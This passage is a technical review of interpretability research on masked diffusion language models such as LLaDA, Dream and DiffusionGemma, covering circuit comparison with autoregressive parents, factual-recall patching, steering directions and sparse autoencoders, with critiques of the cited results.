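In a diffusion model, an edge has one score per denoising step, because the text on the canvas changes between steps. For a 13-step answer from a model the size of LLaMA-2-7B, that comes to about 21 million scores.

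The corrupted prompt also needs more care. Kong and colleagues change only the visible words that determine the answer, and keep the masked positions and the denoising schedule the same in both runs. In a task about later years, for example, they change 1352 to 1301. This matters particularly for EAP-IG, because if a position held a mask in one run and a word in the other, the averaging would include vectors between the two that never occur in training. Different numbers of masks would also shift the model's estimate of how much text is masked, so the scores would pick up components that track the amount of masking.

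Guo and colleagues corrupted LLaDA's input by masking the subject of a fact. They reasoned that the model was trained on masked inputs, whereas the usual method, adding random noise to the subject's embeddings, produces inputs unlike any in its training. The corrupted run then has slightly more masks than the clean run, which is probably a small problem when the subject is two or three tokens.

From the second step onwards, the canvas contains words that the model chose in earlier steps. If both runs use the clean run's words, the corrupted prompt is paired with a partial answer that doesn't fit it. If each run keeps its own words, the scores mix the effect of the prompt with that of the canvas. Kong and colleagues' rule of changing only the prompt amounts to the first option. This makes the results easier to interpret, but the corrupted run's text is odd at late steps.

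### Combining the scores

To get one circuit for a whole answer, Kong and colleagues average each edge's scores over the steps. Here is how three invented edges would fare over 12 steps:

| Scores | Average | Average size, ignoring sign | Largest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at every step | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 at one step, 0 at the others | 0.75 | 0.75 | 9 |
| 4 at six steps, −4 at the other six | 0 | 4 | 4 |

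A plain average ranks the steady edge highest, even though its effect is always small. The edge with a single score of 9 might determine a word at the step when the sampler commits it. In LLaDA and Dream, later steps can't change that word, so including them only dilutes the score. Scoring each word at the step when the sampler commits it would avoid this.

Kong and colleagues report that the selected components overlap by more than 70% between steps, and that most of the variation is in the edges between components. An average across steps is therefore a reasonable summary of which components take part, but a poorer summary of how information moves between them, which a circuit is supposed to describe.

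Averaging also leaves out any effect that one step has on the next. A gradient can't pass through the choice of a discrete token, so EAP-IG measures what an edge does to the predictions of its own step. Yao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *TimeROME-DLM*, let the effects play out instead. They added noise to the subject of a fact in LLaDA's input, restored the clean activations at one layer $\ell$ and one step $k$, and let the sampler carry on by itself. They then measured the gain in the log probability of the correct object $o$ at every later step:

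$$\text{effect}(\ell,k) = \sum_{k'>k} w_{k,k'}\,\big[\log p_{k'}^{\text{patched}}(o) - \log p_{k'}^{\text{corrupted}}(o)\big], \qquad w_{k,k'} \propto e^{-\tau(k'-k)}$$

The decaying weights emphasize the steps just after the patch. The effect was largest for patches at steps 1 and 2 (numbered from 0 to 7), in layers 8 to 19.

In LLaDA, a patch can affect later steps only if it changes which tokens the sampler commits. A late patch has few tokens left to change, so the effect of patching could peak early no matter where the model retrieves the fact. Yao and colleagues also averaged over only eight facts.

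### Where does a diffusion model look up a fact?

Earlier patching studies of autoregressive models traced factual recall to MLPs in the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Yao and colleagues report that this site disappears in diffusion models and that the residual stream carries the effect instead. But *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) found the same MLP site in the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream as in the autoregressive models Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

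The disagreement probably comes from how much each group restored at once. Park and Jo restored the MLP outputs of several adjacent layers together, because a single layer's contribution is small. Yao and colleagues restored one layer at a time. The residual stream at layer 15 contains everything that the MLPs in layers 0 to 14 have written, so restoring it will nearly always have a larger effect than restoring a single MLP. Guo and colleagues' results on LLaDA support this explanation. No single MLP restored more than about 3% of the lost probability, but the MLPs in layers 1 to 8 together restored 78%. Scoring edges one at a time has the same weakness, since it can give low scores to components that matter a great deal as a group.

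LLaDA has the same recall site as Llama 3 although it was never an autoregressive model, so transformers may develop this site however they are trained. Dream may therefore not have inherited its site from Qwen. The smaller contribution from early attention layers that Park and Jo found in both Qwen and Dream is a better sign of inheritance. They also found that the effect at the shared site was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even when they compared facts to which both models of a pair gave similar probabilities.

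Park and Jo then edited facts by rewriting weights at this site, which gives a practical measure of how much the denoising step matters. They fitted each edit with the whole answer masked. This worked for one-token answers, but as answers got longer, the edits failed far more often in the diffusion models than in the autoregressive ones. During generation, part of a longer answer is already visible, and the fitting had not covered that case. Adding partly visible answers to the fitting restored much of the performance. An intervention that works at the first step may therefore fail at a later one, even at the same layer and position.

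### Comparing a model with its parent

Kong and colleagues' circuit study addresses conversion most directly. It uses the same two pairs of models as their logit lens readings (Qwen2.5 with Dream, LLaMA-2 with DiffuLLaMA) and four tasks:

| Task | Example (answer in capitals) | Denoising steps | Kong and colleagues' group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | John and Mary went to the store. John gave a toy to MARY | 1 | prefix-based |
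| Greater-Than | The movie was released in the year 1975. It became popular in the year 1976 (the second year) | 2 | prefix-based |
| Countdown | Target: 24. Numbers: 4, 6, 8. Equation: 6 * (8 - 4) (the expression) | 12 or 13 | global |
| Semantic infilling | The chef chopped the FRESH VEGETABLES and added them to the boiling soup | 3 or 4 | global |

The tasks were grouped by whether the text after a missing token made Dream less uncertain about that token. If it did, the task was called global. If not, the task was called prefix-based, meaning that the earlier text is enough.

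For each pair of models and each task, they took 500 examples that both models solved, scored the edges with EAP-IG, and kept the 1,000 edges with the largest scores. They then compared the two sets of edges in two main ways. Edge overlap is the number of edges in both sets divided by the number in either. The centre of gravity is the average layer of the circuit, weighted by score:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|E_{\text{parent}} \cap E_{\text{diffusion}}|}{|E_{\text{parent}} \cup E_{\text{diffusion}}|}, \qquad \text{centre} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, A_\ell}{\sum_\ell A_\ell}$$

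A component's score is the sum of the scores of its edges in both directions, and $A_\ell$ is the total over the components in layer $\ell$. Take a miniature case with components in layers 2, 4, 10 and 20, and three edges per model:

| Edge | Parent | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| layer 2 → layer 10 | 2 | 2 |
| layer 10 → layer 20 | 4 | not kept |
| layer 2 → layer 20 | 1 | not kept |
| layer 2 → layer 4 | not kept | 6 |
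| layer 4 → layer 10 | not kept | 1 |

One of the five edges is in both sets, so the overlap is 0.2. In the parent, the component in layer 2 scores $2 + 1 = 3$, the one in layer 10 scores $2 + 4 = 6$, and the one in layer 20 scores $4 + 1 = 5$. The centre is $(2 \times 3 + 10 \times 6 + 20 \times 5)/14 = 11.9$. The same calculation for the diffusion model gives 4.1.

These are the results for the real models. The number of shared edges follows from the overlap.

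| Task | Pair | Edge overlap | Shared edges, of 1,000 | Centre: parent → diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Qwen / Dream | .193 | 324 | 17.5 → 20.4 |
| Indirect object | LLaMA-2 / DiffuLLaMA | .088 | 162 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Greater-Than | Qwen / Dream | .290 | 450 | 18.7 → 14.4 |
| Greater-Than | LLaMA-2 / DiffuLLaMA | .054 | 102 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen / Dream | .008 | 16 | 16.5 → 4.8 |
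| Countdown | LLaMA-2 / DiffuLLaMA | .032 | 62 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Semantic infilling | Qwen / Dream | .225 | 367 | 13.7 → 3.8 |
| Semantic infilling | LLaMA-2 / DiffuLLaMA | .018 | 35 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

Two random sets of 1,000 edges would share about one edge, so all eight pairs of circuits overlap more than they would by chance. Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion preserves inherited circuits on prefix-based tasks, but that on global tasks the model no longer uses many of them and does more of its computation in early layers.

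### Do prefix-based tasks keep their old pathways?

The table only partly supports this conclusion. Greater-Than is prefix-based, but its centre moves earlier in both pairs, by 4.3 and 5.6 layers. In Qwen and Dream, semantic infilling keeps more edges than indirect object identification does, although infilling is supposed to be a global task.

Kong and colleagues also report the overlap between each model's 100 highest-scoring components, and the pattern is similar. For Qwen and Dream, this overlap corresponds to 19 shared components on indirect object identification and 17 on Countdown, compared with 68 on Greater-Than and 60 on semantic infilling. By this measure the tasks do fall into two groups, but each group has one prefix-based and one global task.

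The centre of gravity separates the groups better, but one of its values is in doubt. To check whether the number of steps explained the results, Kong and colleagues repeated semantic infilling on Qwen and Dream with two steps and with four. Dream's centre was 10.6 with two steps and 10.7 with four. The main result, 3.8, came from three steps, and there is no obvious reason for three steps to differ so much from both two and four. If Dream's centre is really about 10.6, it shifts about three layers from Qwen's, less than on Greater-Than, and Countdown is the only task with a dramatic shift in this pair.

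Overlap also depends heavily on choices unrelated to conversion. On Greater-Than, going from two steps to four reduced it from .290 to .168. On indirect object identification, using a different corrupted prompt, which swapped the roles of the two names, raised it from .193 to .390. That increase is larger than the gap in overlap between indirect object identification and Countdown. The centres moved by less than 1.5 layers in both checks, so they are the more robust measure.

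The published results also conflict with each other. Kong and colleagues list 30 top edges per model for two of the tasks. On Countdown, Qwen's and Dream's lists share 12 edges. If these are the 30 highest-scoring edges, the two models' top 50 edges must also share at least 12, for an overlap of at least $12/88 = .136$. Yet they report an overlap of at most .041 for every circuit size from 50 to 1,000 edges. LLaMA-2's and DiffuLLaMA's lists for indirect object identification share 20 edges, which is also too many for the reported overlap. The lists may follow a different ranking, but the figure of .008 needs some caution until someone resolves this conflict.

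The centre of 4.8 may also be misleading, given Dream's list for Countdown. Of its 30 edges, 14 lie within layers 0 and 1, 16 run from layer 21 or later towards the output, and none touches layers 2 to 20. An average can fall at layer 4.8 even if little happens there, and the change in Dream may be that the very first layers became important alongside the last ones. Plotting the scores by layer would be more informative than their average.

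Dream's behaviour also suggests some continuity. According to *MDPO* (2025), Dream tends to be most confident about the earliest masked positions, much like an autoregressive model, whereas LLaDA is confident about positions at both ends. If this holds on Countdown, Dream writes its equations roughly from left to right, as Qwen does, even though the two models' circuits have least in common on that task.

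### Switching parts off

Kong and colleagues ran two ablation experiments to check that the edges and components they had found affect the answers. On indirect object identification, accuracy fell to 28.1% when they removed the edges that an autoregressive model and its diffusion counterpart share, but stayed at 92.4% when they removed an equal number of random unshared edges. The shared edges clearly matter, but this may be because they have high scores rather than because both models use them. An edge that makes the top 1,000 in both models probably scores high in each, and removing high-scoring edges should do more damage whether or not they are shared. Separating the two explanations would require a control that removes unshared edges with similar scores.

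On Countdown, Kong and colleagues zeroed the outputs of the most important components in layers 2 to 8 of a diffusion model. Accuracy fell from 91.2% to 35.2%, but only to 89.4% when they zeroed random components or components in layers 16 to 24. This is the best evidence that the early layers contribute to the task. It doesn't show that conversion made them important, because the paper reports no such ablation for the autoregressive parent, which may need its early layers just as much.

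Setting components to zero is another weakness. Hanna and colleagues repeat a warning that zeros can lie outside the normal range of activations and break a model even when the component is unimportant. Zeroing a component in layer 2 also affects more of the network than zeroing one in layer 16, so random components from the same early layers would be a fairer comparison.

### How complete are these circuits?

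Kong and colleagues say that differences between the two pairs could come from the original models, the training data or the training recipe. They also describe the 1,000 edges as a common size for comparison, not as a complete circuit for any task. In LLaMA-2-7B, 1,000 edges is about 0.06% of the total, far below the 1–2% Hanna and colleagues aimed for in GPT-2 small.

Hanna and colleagues also found that overlap can be a poor guide to whether two circuits do the same job. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for naming a word's category and the circuit for matching capitals to countries had a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. Dream and Qwen have matching heads and layers, so researchers could run the equivalent test by keeping only Qwen's circuit active in Dream and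 checking whether Dream can still solve the problem. A circuit with few shared edges might still work if those edges are the important ones.

Finally, the comparison covers only problems that both models solved. This keeps failed attempts from affecting the traced circuits, but it also excludes the problems that Dream can solve and Qwen cannot. Those problems are the most likely to depend on a new way of planning ahead, if conversion gave Dream one.

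## Where and when should a steering direction be read and applied?

Circuit analysis looks for the parts of a network that produce a behaviour. Steering tries to change the behaviour without knowing the circuit, by adding a vector to the residual stream. The simplest way to find such a vector is to compare two sets of prompts, for example 100 that ask for a cheerful letter and 100 that ask for a gloomy one. The researcher runs the model on all of them, saves the residual vector at one layer $\ell$ and one position $i$, and subtracts one average from the other:

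$$v_i^{(\ell)} = \mu_{+,i}^{(\ell)} - \mu_{-,i}^{(\ell)}$$

Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out, and the remainder should mostly reflect the difference between cheerful and gloomy. This is the steering direction. During generation, the researcher adds a multiple of it:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the text towards cheerful and a negative one towards gloomy. If $\alpha$ is too large, the text falls apart.

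### Where the difference is exactly zero

Chat models wrap the user's text in a template, a fixed set of tokens that mark where the user's turn begins and ends. Suppose a researcher reads the direction at a template token before the user's text. Under causal attention, each layer computes the vector at position $i$ only from positions 1 to $i$:

$$h_i^{(\ell+1)} = F_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell)},\dots,h_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

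The tokens at positions 1 to $i$ are the same in every prompt, so their embeddings are too. If the vectors at these positions are identical across prompts at one layer, the formula makes them identical at the next, so they are identical at every layer. Both averages are then the same vector, and $v_i^{(\ell)} = 0$ regardless of how many prompts the researcher uses or how much they differ after position $i$.

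In practice, rounding errors can leave a tiny difference. Researchers often scale a steering direction to length 1, which would turn those errors into a full-sized vector of noise. Checking the length before scaling would catch this.

The same argument applies to any words that all the prompts share at the start of the user's text. If every prompt begins "Write a cheerful letter" or "Write a gloomy letter", the difference is also zero at "Write" and "a", and first becomes non-zero at "cheerful" and "gloomy". Only the template tokens after the user's text can reflect the whole request, so researchers who work on autoregressive models usually read the direction there.

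With bidirectional attention, $F_\ell$ takes the vectors at all positions as input. The opening template tokens still have the same embeddings in every prompt, but their vectors can differ between prompts after the first attention layer. LLaDA and Dream both use bidirectional attention over the prompt, so it is possible to look for a direction at the opening tokens in either model. The model may not store information about the request there, so whether those tokens hold a useful direction has to be tested.

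DiffusionGemma is an exception. Google describes its prompt encoding as causal, and Engels and colleagues note that the prompt's keys and values stay fixed during denoising. The zero-difference argument should therefore still apply to the prompt, even though the canvas uses bidirectional attention.

This design also affects where steering can act. vLLM (2026), a project that develops software for running language models, describes a causal mode that writes to the KV cache and a denoising mode that only reads from it, both using the same weights. A vector added only during denoising therefore never changes the prompt's activations. Adding it while the model processes the prompt changes the cache that every later denoising step uses. The causal mode runs again on each finished canvas, so continuing to add the vector then would also alter how the model encodes its own earlier text.

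### Reading a direction from the canvas

LLaDA predicts the first word of the answer from the first position on the canvas, so that position is a natural counterpart to the last prompt token of an autoregressive model. At the first denoising step, the canvas contains only masks, so any difference in activations there must come from the prompts.

At later steps, unequal mask rates can distort a steering direction, just as they can mislead a probe. If the two sets of answers have mask rates $r_+$ and $r_-$, the difference between the averages splits into two parts:

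$$\mu_+(r_+) - \mu_-(r_-) = \big[\mu_+(r_+) - \mu_-(r_+)\big] + \big[\mu_-(r_+) - \mu_-(r_-)\big]$$

The first part compares the two sets at the same mask rate, which is the comparison the researcher wants. The second is the effect of having more or fewer masks. If cheerful letters are 40% masked at some step and gloomy ones 60%, the resulting direction would partly represent being further along in unmasking. Adding it could then make the model more confident regardless of the letter's mood. Rulli and colleagues' swaps of the progress signal had this effect on confidence. If both sets have the same mask rate, the second part is zero.

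### Refusal

The best-known steering direction concerns refusal. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) report that Arditi and colleagues found an approximately one-dimensional refusal direction in autoregressive models in 2024. In LLaDA and related models, Shnaidman and colleagues could read refusal-related information at positions both before and after the user's instruction. Early denoising steps mattered most, and the direction did not transfer reliably to an autoregressive model.

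The first result fits the argument above, since under causal attention there would have been nothing to read at positions before the instruction. The failed transfer is harder to interpret. Shnaidman and colleagues take it as evidence that the representation depends on the architecture, but the two models were also trained separately. Even two autoregressive models with different random starting weights would not necessarily use the same coordinates.

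### All positions or only the masked ones

After finding a direction, a researcher who works on a diffusion model has to choose where to add it. Wang and colleagues write the choice as a switch $s_{i,k}$, which is 1 if position $i$ receives the vector at denoising step $k$ and 0 if it doesn't:

$$h_{i,k} \leftarrow h_{i,k} + \alpha\, m\, s_{i,k}\, v$$

Here $m$ is a scale that they set for each sample. They consider steering all positions and steering only those that are still masked.

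LLaDA predicts missing tokens at the masked positions, so steering those positions alone acts directly on every prediction that can still change the answer. Steering the filled positions as well can affect these predictions only indirectly, through attention. This may help, but it also distorts the model's representations of tokens that are already final.

Dream predicts each token from the position before it, so steering only the masks would miss some of the predictions. In "about a □ pig", the prediction for the gap comes from "a", which would not receive the steering vector. Late in denoising, when most of the remaining masks stand alone between visible words, masked-only steering would miss nearly all the positions that produce the remaining words. Wang and colleagues steered all positions in Dream and only the masks in LLaDA, which avoids this problem but makes the two models harder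 to compare.

### Every step or only some

LLaDA and Dream can't revise committed tokens, so steering that starts late has fewer tokens left to affect. If the sampler fills an equal number of positions at each of $K$ steps, steering that begins after step $k$ can affect only a share $1 - k/K$ of the tokens. Tokens committed early also become context for all later ones, which is another reason to steer early.

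Zhou and colleagues measured when topic, sentiment and style appear in text generated without steering by tracking how the activity of features related to each attribute grew. In MDLM, half of the growth for topic occurred by step 22 of 1,024, and half of the growth for sentiment by step 232. In LLaDA's deepest measured layer, about 72% of the growth for sentiment came in the first eighth of the steps, compared with 27% to 35% for topic and style. In Dream, all the growth came in the last quarter of the steps.

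They then varied the steering strength to match. They divided the steps into blocks and gave each block a weight equal to its share of the growth divided by the largest share, so the block with the most growth had a weight of 1. If one block had 72% of the growth and the other seven had 4% each, those seven would each have a weight of about 0.06. With blocks of equal length, the block with 72% of the growth would also receive 72% of the total steering strength.

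A simple model gives the reasoning behind this schedule. Suppose steering with strength $\alpha_t$ at step $t$ moves the attribute by $s_t\alpha_t$ and damages the text by $\tfrac12 c_t\alpha_t^2$. To reach a given total change with the least damage, the strengths should satisfy

$$\alpha_t \propto \frac{s_t}{c_t}$$

Suppose there are four steps, with $s = (3, 1, 0, 0)$, every $c_t = 1$, and a target of 4. Constant steering needs $\alpha = 1$ at every step and causes damage of 2. The best schedule, $(1.2, 0.4, 0, 0)$, reaches the same target with damage of 0.8.

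This model treats the steps as independent, although the text that steering produces at one step changes what steering can do at the next. Zhou and colleagues also can't observe $s_t$, so they use the growth of the features as a stand-in. But an attribute may not be easiest to change at the time when it grows by itself. Similarly, the layers where linear probes best read the progress signal in LLaDA and Dream were poor places to change it.

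The table gives the average results for steering one attribute at a time. Each cell shows a classifier's confidence that the text has the intended attribute, followed by a language model's rating of fluency from 1 to 5. The two middle columns show results for steering with features from sparse autoencoders, and the last column shows results for steering with a difference of means at constant strength.

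| | No steering | Constant | Scheduled | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 34.2%, 2.32 | 89.5%, 2.06 | 89.1%, 2.15 | 69.9%, 1.34 |
| SEDD | 33.4%, 2.23 | 97.7%, 2.00 | 89.1%, 2.17 | 97.1%, 2.12 |
| LLaDA | 35.1%, 3.56 | 95.0%, 2.56 | 84.8%, 2.97 | 52.8%, 3.41 |
| Dream | 30.8%, 3.75 | 99.5%, 2.05 | 98.8%, 2.21 | 95.5%, 2.96 |

Scheduled steering produces more fluent text in all four models, but in SEDD and LLaDA it has a weaker effect on the attribute. To separate these effects, Zhou and colleagues compared the schedules at equal confidence and found that scheduled steering had better quality in 82.2% of comparisons. At equal quality, it had higher confidence in only 46.7%. A method that is clearly better by the first comparison should normally be better by the second too, but many of the confidence comparisons may be near-ties, since both schedules often reach about the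 same maximum confidence. The schedule seems to reduce the damage to the text without consistently making steering stronger.

Dream's features grow only in the last quarter of the steps, so by the formula the schedule applies no steering before then. Surprisingly, the classifier's confidence still reached 98.8%, even though most of the text should already be fixed by that point. Perhaps a few strongly worded phrases are enough to produce a high classifier score, which would fit the low fluency score. Early steps matter for refusal, but this doesn't seem to be a general rule for masked diffusion models.

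The difference of means also did much better on Dream than on LLaDA, where even putting an instruction in the prompt worked better (63.6%). This may be because Dream was adapted from an autoregressive model, or because the strengths Zhou and colleagues tried, from 1 to 20, didn't suit LLaDA's activations. They picked the strength with the highest confidence among those that kept at least half the original fluency. LLaDA's fluency barely fell at the chosen strength, so either stronger steering stopped helping or the range ended too early. Confidence and fluency measurements at each strength would distinguish these two possibilities.

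None of this carries over directly to DiffusionGemma, because later steps can replace any token on the canvas. A word produced by early steering may be replaced once the steering stops, but the self-conditioning vectors pass some of the steering's effect to the next step even if the word disappears. The best time to steer DiffusionGemma could therefore be quite different.

### Wang and colleagues' steering test

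Wang and colleagues compared steering in diffusion models with steering in autoregressive ones. They took their directions from sparse autoencoders, trained separately for each model, instead of from differences of means. For Dream and LLaDA, they trained one set of autoencoders on masked positions and another on visible ones.

Each test began with a neutral opening such as "The news mentioned" or "Once upon a time," and the model wrote 30 tokens. The diffusion models took 30 denoising steps and received the vector at every step. Wang and colleagues used five openings for each feature and calculated three scores. $C$ is the increase in how strongly the text expresses the concept, on a normalised scale. $P$ is the relative fall in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to a language model, so a negative $P$ means that steering made the text less natural. $S$ combines them:

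$$P = \frac{\text{perplexity before} - \text{perplexity after}}{\text{perplexity before}}, \qquad S = C + 0.3\,P$$

These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B and Dream. In each Dream cell, the first figure is for features from masked positions and the second for features from visible ones.

| Layer | Qwen, $C$ | Dream, $C$ | Qwen, $S$ | Dream, $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.11, 0.10 |
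| 5 | 0.18 | 0.13, 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.11, 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.17, 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.13, 0.10 |
| 14 | 0.22 | 0.22, 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.11, 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.28 | 0.35, 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.24, 0.16 |
| 27 | 0.03 | 0.29, 0.33 | −0.02 | 0.38 for visible, 0.29 for masked |

Dream has the higher overall score at five of the six layers. The exception is layer 14, where the concept appeared about as strongly in both models but Dream's text degraded more. Wang and colleagues conclude that diffusion steering often outperforms autoregressive steering, typically by a factor of 2 to 10 in deep layers. For this pair, the best ratio at layer 23 is only 1.6, and the ratio at layer 27 isn't meaningful because Qwen's score is negative.

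Up to layer 14, steering expressed the concept about as well in Qwen as in Dream (the $C$ columns), and Dream's advantage came from keeping the text more natural. The two models differ greatly in $C$ only at layer 27.

The combined score can also mislead, because $P$ has no lower limit. LLaMA-3-8B scored −2.29 at layer 1 with a $C$ of 0.08, so $P$ was about −7.9 and perplexity rose almost ninefold. A few ruined texts could produce that average. Low perplexity isn't always good, because repetitive text is easy to predict. Zhou and colleagues found that strong steering made LLaDA repeat itself and lowered its perplexity, though in Dream perplexity followed fluency ratings closely.

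### Does repeated steering make the comparison unfair?

The steering vector was added far more often in Dream than in Qwen. If the opening has five tokens and the researcher steers every position, writing 30 more tokens takes 34 additions in Qwen, five for the opening and 29 for the generated tokens, because the last token is never fed back in. Dream processes all 35 positions at each of 30 steps, which makes 1,050 additions. In LLaDA, steering only the masked positions and filling one per step takes $30 + 29 + \dots + 1 = 465$ additions.

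These totals exaggerate the difference. Dream and LLaDA recompute their activations at every step, so the additions don't accumulate, and each position receives the steering vector at most once per forward pass. Qwen caches the steered keys and values of earlier tokens, so that steering continues to affect later tokens. Steering a diffusion model at only one step would make the comparison less equal, because the effect would disappear at the next step except through the tokens it had already changed.

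Still, Dream's repeated steps give steering extra chances to work, because a steered word that doesn't appear at a masked position in one step may appear in the next. Predictions at masked positions are also less certain early on, when there is little text around them, so a small push can change them more easily. Suppose steering adds 3 to the logit of a word with a probability of 1%, which raises its probability to about 17%. If the strongest rival started at 60%, it remains the most likely word at about 50%, but if it started at 5%, the steered word is now the most likely by a wide margin.

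This could help explain Dream's high score at layer 27, which is the last layer if the numbering starts at zero. A vector added there goes almost straight to the output matrix and changes the logits in much the same way at every position. Qwen predicts each word from the full text to its left, and its predictions may usually be too confident for this change to affect them. In Dream, the vector acts on many uncertain positions at once, and any steered word that the sampler commits becomes context for the rest. If so, the high score reflects how Dream generates text more than what layer 27 represents.

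The sampler's choices can change a text's attributes even without any change to the activations. Aigueperse, Buurmeijer and colleagues (2026), in *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation*, let LLaDA and Dream make their usual predictions but changed which ones the sampler committed first. They first filled in all the masks provisionally and scored the text for an attribute such as negative sentiment. They then deleted each provisional word in turn to see how much the score fell. The rank of a position combined the model's confidence $q$ with this contribution, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

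$$\text{rank score} = \lambda q + (1-\lambda)\,\bar\Delta$$

With $\lambda = 0.75$, a word with a confidence of 0.9 and no contribution scores 0.675. A word with a confidence of 0.7 and the largest contribution scores 0.775, so the sampler commits it first. Lowering $\lambda$ steadily strengthened the attribute and raised the perplexity, both with and without activation steering. Changing how many tokens the sampler commits per step also produced a steady trade-off. The result of activation steering in a diffusion model therefore also depends on the sampler and its settings, such as the decoding order.

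Wang and colleagues matched the length of the text and state that they used the same range of strengths for all models. But their settings list a strength of 2.0 for Qwen and between 1.0 and 3.0 for Dream, with 3.0 in most of the Dream tests. It isn't clear which strength produced the main results. The features also differ because each model had its own autoencoder, so one model may have been tested on easier concepts than the other.

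Dream's connection to Qwen makes it possible to remove some of these differences. A researcher could add the same directions to both models, at strengths that raise perplexity equally, and make Dream fill its canvas from left to right, one token per step. Steering only the vector that predicts the next token to be committed would then give both models the same number of additions. If Dream still expressed the concepts more strongly, the cause would more likely be its representations than the repeated steps.

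### Eleven directions from Gemma 4

Researchers have moved steering directions, along with probes and the Jacobian lens, from Gemma 4 to DiffusionGemma. They took 11 concepts, including happiness, from earlier work on steering. They computed a direction for each concept by averaging the last-token activations of the positive examples and subtracting the same average for the negative examples. They did this separately for Gemma 4, DiffusionGemma with causal attention and DiffusionGemma with bidirectional attention. The zero-difference problem doesn't arise because the last token can attend to the whole text in all three cases.

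They then added each direction at a fixed strength in layers 9 to 19 while a model completed a neutral prompt, and repeated the run with the direction subtracted. A judge saw the two texts in random order and had to pick the one written with the direction added, so guessing would be right half the time.

Steering directions from Gemma 4 largely worked in DiffusionGemma. The happiness direction, for example, steered both models on the same prompt. This is stronger evidence of shared structure than the probe results, because the directions changed what DiffusionGemma wrote.

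In some runs, the researchers added the direction at the last 80% of the prompt's positions. In DiffusionGemma, this changes the cache without repeatedly adding the direction to the canvas, so it is closer to steering an autoregressive model than Wang and colleagues' test on Dream was.

However, the judging method makes success fairly easy. The two texts were steered in opposite directions, so the difference between them is about twice what the judge would see between a steered text and an ordinary one. A direction could also pass if only subtracting it had an effect, for example if subtracting it made the text sad but adding it changed nothing. The judge didn't have to rate fluency either, so a high score doesn't mean the steering is usable. Adding an unsteered text to the comparison would address the first two problems.

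DiffusionGemma's result may also help explain why LLaDA's directions failed to transfer to an autoregressive model. DiffusionGemma generates text by denoising, but it started with Gemma 4's weights, and Gemma 4's directions still work in it. Starting from the same weights may therefore matter more for transfer than generating text the same way. The comparison is loose because the two tests used different behaviours, and one moved directions from an autoregressive model to a diffusion model while the other did the reverse. Moving directions from Qwen to Dream would be more informative, since Dream started with Qwen's weights but reads its prompts with bidirectional attention, as LLaDA does.

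## What changes when sparse autoencoders are trained on denoising activations?

A researcher has to pick a concept and collect examples of it before training a probe or computing a steering direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of directions from unlabeled activations, and the researcher works out afterwards what each one represents.

The main studies of diffusion language models use Top-K SAEs. Given a residual vector $x$, a Top-K SAE computes

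$$h = \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_E\,x + b_E)\big), \qquad \hat x = W_D\,h + b_D = b_D + \sum_j h_j v_j$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and TopK keeps the $K$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each entry $h_j$ is the activation of one feature, whose direction $v_j$ is a column of $W_D$. The vector $b_D$ is the same for every input. Training minimises the squared error $\|x - \hat x\|^2$.

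Suppose an SAE has six features and $K = 2$, and ReLU gives (0, 3.1, 0.2, 0, 1.4, 0.3). TopK keeps 3.1 and 1.4, so the reconstruction is $b_D + 3.1\,v_2 + 1.4\,v_5$. If feature 2 responds to sports and feature 5 to plural nouns, the vector probably belongs to a word like "goalkeepers". An SAE usually has more features than $x$ has numbers, so without the limit on active features, it could copy $x$ perfectly using features that mean nothing individually.

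### Masked or visible positions

Before training an SAE on a masked diffusion model, a researcher has to choose the mask rates and the positions that supply the activations.

Researchers had already trained SAEs on image diffusion models. A model such as Stable Diffusion runs one denoising network over many steps, and the SAE rewrites that network's activations as sparse features (*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, 2026). Wang and colleagues cite image work in which amplifying or erasing such features changed a concept with few side effects. Image researchers also have to decide whether to train one SAE per step or one for all steps. But a partly filled text canvas mixes masks with clean words, whereas noise affects the whole image at once.

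Wang and colleagues trained each SAE on all mask rates together and separated the two kinds of position. They masked each passage at a random rate $t$, as in LLaDA's own training, and ran the model once. One SAE learned from the vectors at masked positions and another from those at visible positions. If $S$ is the chosen set of positions, the reconstruction part of their objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\,\text{passage},\;t,\;\text{masks}}\left[\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\|x_i - \hat x_i\|^2\right]$$

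This formula gives every passage the same weight, but in the paper's description of the training pipeline, each position is one example. Heavily masked passages would then supply most of the masked positions, and lightly masked passages most of the visible ones. On average, a masked position would come from a passage with two thirds of its tokens hidden, and a visible position from one with a third hidden. A difference between the two SAEs could therefore reflect the mask rate as well as the kind of position.

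Wang and colleagues trained SAEs for Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and two autoregressive baselines, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. Each SAE had about 16,000 features and was trained on 150 million tokens of the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text. The SAEs covered six layers in each model (1, 5, 10, 14, 23 and 27 in Dream and Qwen; 1, 6, 11, 16, 26 and 30 in LLaDA and LLaMA) and six sparsity settings. Dream was adapted from Qwen, while LLaMA-3 was trained separately from LLaDA and is only similar in size.

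The SAEs that Zhou and colleagues used for scheduled steering were also trained at uniformly distributed mask rates. They had 12,288 to 16,384 features, with 32 active at a time. Features for topic, sentiment and style were active mostly at masked positions during the early and middle steps. For attributes that appear before the words do, 55% to 80% of the features' activity occurred there. This suggests that the features help to predict words instead of just recognising them. But most positions are masked early in generation, so the percentages mean little without the share of positions masked at the same steps.

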